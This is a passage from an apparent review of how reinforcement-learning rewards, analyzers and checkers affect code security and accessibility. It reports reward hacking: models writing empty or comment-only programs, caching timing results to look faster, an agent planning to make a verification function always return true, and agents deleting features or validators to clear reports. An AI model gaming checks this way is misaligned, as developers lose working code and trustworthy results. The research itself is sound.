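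Yao and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Joining strings may have been a slightly more reliable way to pass the tests, because a parameterised query fails if the number of values doesn't match the number of placeholders, and a program that crashes loses reward. As string joining became more common, it could then have displaced parameterised queries. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a test-based reward can make a defect much more common, at least when small models train on a few hundred similar tasks.

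### A learned vulnerability score

Some analyzers need code that compiles, and many are too slow to score thousands of programs at every step of training. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyzer with a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Their system, SecCoderX, starts from existing collections of vulnerable code:

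1. A strong model reads each vulnerable snippet and suggests projects in which such code could arise. It then writes programming requests for those projects that are likely to lead to the same weakness. This gives 24,000 requests covering 24 types of weakness and five languages.
2. The researchers train a model with 8 billion parameters to explain what a piece of code does, consider which weaknesses it could have, and give a verdict. They train it first on worked examples from GPT-4.1 and then by reinforcement learning on labelled code.
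3. The coding model answers the requests, and the vulnerability model checks each answer for the type of weakness that the request was meant to provoke.

The vulnerability model can't supply the whole reward, because, as the paper puts it, "empty code would always be 'safe'". Writing tests for 24,000 requests would cost too much. SecCoderX instead compares each program with what the coding model wrote for the same request before training:

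reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format. V is 2 if the vulnerability model finds no weakness and 0 if it finds one. L is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it has 30–50% fewer, and −2 if the difference is more than 50% in either direction. S, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs' structures are, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

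Here is how this would score four correctly formatted answers to a request for the sign-up function, with assumed values for S:

| Program | V | L | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with a joined query | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The original with a parameterised query | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| A secure program that is 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| An empty program | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

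Because of the multiplication, a secure program earns the large bonus only if it also keeps roughly its original length. But when L is negative, a closer match to the original structure lowers the reward. If S for the shortened program were 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.7.

The reward also does not measure whether the program works. If the original program was broken, a secure version with the same fault gets the full bonus.

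The results are modest but consistent. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, averaged over two benchmarks, while the functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined measure, which counts the functional score only for secure programs, rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for this model and by 2.0 and 3.5 points for the other two. The abstract's figure of about 10% is a relative improvement. Two earlier training methods lowered the combined measure for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to about 20%, because much less of the code worked.

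Wu, Du and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the vulnerability score, the share of secure code fell by 6 points. Without the structure check, the functional score fell by 5.6 points, but the share of secure code rose by 2 and the combined measure by 0.5. So the structure check helps keep code working but makes it somewhat less secure, and it isn't clear that the check is worth including.

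Across four test sets, the vulnerability model detected 81% of the vulnerable code, but about four in ten of its warnings were false. Specifying which type of weakness to look for made it more accurate, but it also means the reward largely does not reflect other types of weakness in the same program.

### A security score that never varies

A model learns nothing from a security term if every program gets the same security score. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) combined a functional score, weighted 0.6, with a security score from Bandit, weighted 0.4. They trained a small model on competitive-programming problems and then tested four versions of it on 20 problems each. Bandit flagged no issues in any of the programs, so they all received the full security score of 1.

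Adding 0.4 to every reward has no effect on training. Suppose two programs earn 0.1 and 0.3 for function, or 0.5 and 0.7 with the constant. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves -0.1 and 0.1 in both cases. Sijwali and Saha used PPO, an older method that subtracts a predicted reward instead, and the constant also cancels there once the prediction includes it. Three of their four versions had an average reward of 0.40 and the fourth had 0.41, so nearly all the measured reward came from the constant.

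The choice of tasks explains this. A typical competition program reads some numbers and prints others, so it has few opportunities for SQL injection. (The pilot can't show whether the programs written during training were equally clean.) SecCoderX avoids this shortage of opportunities by training on requests designed to provoke a weakness.

Code can also get a clean report because it does very little. In a larger comparison by Sijwali and Saha, 99.7% of StarCoder2-7B's programs were clean, the highest share of the three models, but only 20% were valid Python and 1.3% passed all the tests. DeepSeek-6.7B solved the most problems (14.3%) and had the lowest clean share (96.3%).

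### Accessibility violations as a reward

In *A11YN*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write accessible web pages. For each of 6,800 requests, the model wrote six pages, a browser displayed them, and the checker axe-core listed the elements with violations. The reward started at 2 and fell by 0.1 for each element with a minor violation, 0.2 for a moderate one, 0.3 for a serious one and 0.4 for a critical one, to a minimum of 0.

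A page with three serious contrast violations therefore scores 1.1, and a page with seven or more scores 0. If all six pages in a group have that many, they tie, and the model learns nothing about accessibility from the request.

On 300 new requests, the weighted number of violations per page element fell from 0.38 to 0.15. The same model reached 0.21 when it instead received violation reports and revised its pages in several steps, which used an average of 4,584 extra tokens per request. The much stronger models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.27 and 0.29 without help.

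The reward has no term for content, so a nearly blank page could score well. The published figures suggest that such pages weren't common. They imply about 47 elements per page before training and 43 after, and GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance at 3.6 out of 5 both times. But nobody tested whether the buttons and forms worked.

About half of the improvement came from one rule, which requires all content to be inside marked regions of the page. Violations of this rule fell from 894 to 143, and wrapping a page's content in a single `<main>` element can remove many at once. Contrast violations fell only from 702 to 418. Yoon and colleagues used axe-core for both training and grading, so the figures exclude any problems it can't detect.

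*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a reward that puts function first. An interface that fails basic checks scores below 0.20. One that passes gets a quality score, which the system multiplies by an accessibility factor between 0.5 and 1. An interface with perfect quality and the worst accessibility gets a total of 0.60, so a polished page that some people can't use can outscore a plainer accessible one. The researchers revised the reward after audits found mismatches between scores and actual results.

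### How a measured proxy gets gamed

An analyzer's findings are a proxy for security. In ordinary code, fewer findings tend to mean better security, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, including programs for which the proxy is wrong. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues trained a model on the quality score alone, and it learned to write empty programs or only comments. In their later tests on APPS+, 99.8% of the programs from the smallest model trained this way were clean, but only 4% worked, compared with 20% before training.

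Adding tests removes most of the benefit of writing nothing, but how the scores are combined matters. Under REAL's average, a program that runs but does nothing useful gets 0.5, the same as a program that works perfectly but contains a joined query. In their survey of rewards, Masud and colleagues recommend counting other signals only for code that passes the tests. The program that does nothing useful would then get 0 instead of 0.5.

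Subtler forms of gaming can get past such a filter. Kadam describes programs that stored old timing results to look faster, and an agent that planned to make a verification function always return true. How models game a reward also depends on the judge. Rewards from analyzers push models towards short code, while human and AI judges tend to favour long answers.

A tool is easier to game when it misses many defects. In one study that Kadam cites, CodeQL detected 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. In another, Bandit flagged 28–46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9–17% of the same programs.

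Even a reliable check covers only the property it measures. Suppose that half of a model's working sign-up forms build SQL queries by joining strings, and that half, independently, lack a label on the email field. In the ideal case, rewarding only the forms that pass both the tests and a SQL injection detector would eliminate the joined queries, but half of the remaining forms would still have no label. A developer could then add an accessibility checker, but one that accepts a placeholder as a name would pass an unlabelled field that has a placeholder. Neither check would remove the deprecated call for the time.

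Properties in real code aren't independent, so training against one defect could make another rarer or more common. The SafeSQL results show how much an unmeasured property can change. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any quality other than the one the training was meant to improve.

### Instructions to the model

Adding an instruction requires no training, but its effects are hard to predict. One sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, while a general accessibility Skill improved contrast but broke some of the websites. Kadam tested four models with one call per task and found that general requests for quality increased the number of maintainability issues in every case.

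Models have more trouble meeting quality requirements when several are combined. According to Kadam, when researchers gave models five at once, almost none of the programs were correct and also met the requirements. The review also reports a trade-off between two common prompting techniques. Asking the model to act as a programmer who follows good practice made the code cleaner but slightly less likely to be correct, while showing it examples made the code more likely to be correct but less clean.

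A narrow instruction is more likely to work, provided the model knows how to carry it out. InsertPrompt, for example, names both the deprecated call and its replacement. Tools can also add the instruction themselves, as the CodeA11y extension by Mowar and colleagues does for programmers who would not think to ask about accessibility.

### Best-of-n sampling and 66 more elaborate techniques

Checking finished code lets a user throw away bad attempts. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n programs for the same request, software ranks them, and the user gets the top one. If 40% of a model's programs have a defect that the ranker can recognise, and the attempts are independent, the chance that four programs all have it is 2.6%. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts won't help. A defect that the ranker can't recognise stays as common as before, unless it is correlated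 with something that the ranker measures.

Best-of-n is an important baseline because most techniques for improving code also call the model several times. A method that drafts, criticises and revises may look better than a single attempt only because it calls the model more often. Kadam tested this possibility after reviewing the 628 studies.

The review found that the target quality improved in 76% of the recorded results. But few of the studies measured any other quality. For nearly three in ten of the improved results, the studies did not report correctness, and in about another quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening and data extraction, and Kadam checked its decisions. An independent engineer who repeated a sample disagreed about the direction of an effect in about one case in five, so the percentages are approximate.

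Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of Gemma 4, and gpt-oss-120b. Each technique was allowed the same number of calls as best-of-n (4, 8 or 16). Best-of-n ranked programs mainly by an analyzer's findings. To avoid favouring it, Kadam compared the techniques on measures that the ranking didn't use, including complexity, assessments by two AI judges and two security benchmarks. Best-of-n matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-criticism, an AI reviewer and retrieved examples in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons with each.

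Fine-tuning and sending the analyzer's findings back to the model for repair both beat best-of-n, but only on the number of issues the analyzer counted. An AI judge rated the code from the repair loop lower for every model.

In a second test, Kadam compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. By the raw averages, 51 improved their target over a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n with a 95% interval for the difference that was entirely above zero, and 22 were worse than best-of-n. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-n, one or two would still seem to beat it by chance, because 2.5% of 66 is 1.65.

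This result is a strong reason to doubt gains that researchers measured against a single attempt, but it doesn't prove that the other 43 techniques are equal to best-of-n. Noise could hide small differences, and the techniques ran on only one model. The baseline also isn't especially simple, because it already contains an analyzer.

With best-of-n, the chosen program failed hidden tests more often as the number of attempts grew on both Gemma models, presumably because the cleanest-looking program isn't always one that works. The repair loop lowered scores on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 points, even though it ran the public tests. However, on programming contests held after the models' training, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The models have probably seen HumanEval+ problems before, so part of the loss may come from changing an answer they had memorized.

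#### Thirteen current models

Kadam also compared thirteen models, adding GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and four others to the original group. Security and maintainability improved with capability, but efficiency did not. The improvements count against the idea that training for function must make every other quality worse. They don't show that capability itself causes the improvement, because developers may also have trained the stronger models for security.

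The leading models still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. In the techniques test, weaker models gained more in absolute terms, so remedies that researchers develop on small models may help the best models less.

### A checker that knows the project's rules

An agent needs information about a rule to repair violations of it. In Wynter's tests with planted defects, agents working alone repaired violations of project rules in fewer than half of their runs. Wynter then gave them findings from CodeAssure, the checker made by Wynter's company. Each finding included the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no code. The agents could make a second attempt if problems remained.

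A run counts as a repair in the table only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. Costs are averages per pull request and include the checker's usage.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost alone | Cost with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
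| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Given the findings, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost. Haiku, the smallest model, cost more than Sonnet because it took more steps.

Agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Working alone, Fable removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. If success had meant only that the defect was gone, Fable's success rate would have been 80%.

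CodeAssure therefore also reports deleted files. With this check, the three models removed the feature in 0, 2 and 7 runs. When Wynter repeated the experiment with only that check turned off, the numbers rose to 17, 29 and 19. So the findings about the original defects alone made Fable delete features less often, but they barely changed Sonnet's behaviour and didn't reduce Haiku's deletions.

The new check also missed some deletions. In two Python pull requests, a function that validated data broke a rule about imports. In 21 attempted repairs across the study, the agent deleted the validator but kept the file, which satisfied both the import rule and the deletion check. Wynter found these cases only by reading the changes and didn't count them as repairs.

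An incomplete report can also make an agent perform worse. One pull request broke four calls to a function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. Haiku fixed all four in every run when it worked alone, but in four of five runs with the checker it fixed only the reported call. But the checker prevented needless work on five correct pull requests. It reported nothing, and the agents left the code unchanged, whereas agents working alone usually changed it.

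The comparison favours CodeAssure because it already had the rules that the defects broke, and because the agents given findings had different instructions and could make a second attempt. The costs also leave out licences and the work of writing the rules. The result that agents delete code to clear a report probably applies more widely than the exact repair rates.

Accessibility tools can use the same cycle of checking and repair. *A11YRepair* (2026) describes a system that divides a page's violations into smaller problems and gives the model the relevant WCAG guidance for each repair.

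### Cost, correctness and coverage

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they show what kind of trade-off to expect and not which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on correctness | Defects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering fine-tuning data | A scan and a training run | HumanEval score 51% before, 50% after | What the analyzer flags |
| SecVecCoder | Two small training runs | More code both working and secure | Types in the paired examples, and some others |
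| REAL | Reinforcement learning with tests and a detector | Working SafeSQL programs up from 65% to 86% | 18 weakness types, or type errors |
| SecCoderX | Training a vulnerability model, then reinforcement learning | Between −1.4 and +2.4 points | One of 24 weakness types per request |
| A11yn | Reinforcement learning with a browser and checker | Not measured | What axe-core flags |
| Instructions | Usually some extra tokens per request | Varies from almost none to large losses | What the instruction names, if the model can do it |
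| Best-of-n | n calls per request | Some losses on older tests, none clear on new ones | What the ranker recognises |
| CodeAssure findings | 1.9–2.8 times the agent's cost, plus writing the rules | One in ten apparent repairs didn't compile or lost the feature | Rules that somebody has written down |

A developer trains a model once, so training makes the most sense for stable defects that arise in many projects, such as SQL injection. The set of deprecated calls changes too often for training to keep up. ReplaceAPI needs only a new list entry to cover another deprecated call, and a registry lookup returns current information whenever an agent runs it. A project's own rules are usually too specific to train into a general model, so a checker or an instruction file suits them better.

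None of these remedies can show whether a chart's description gives the right amounts, or whether a server should keep a folder private when nobody has said so. An agent would have to get that information from someone who knows what the chart or folder is for.
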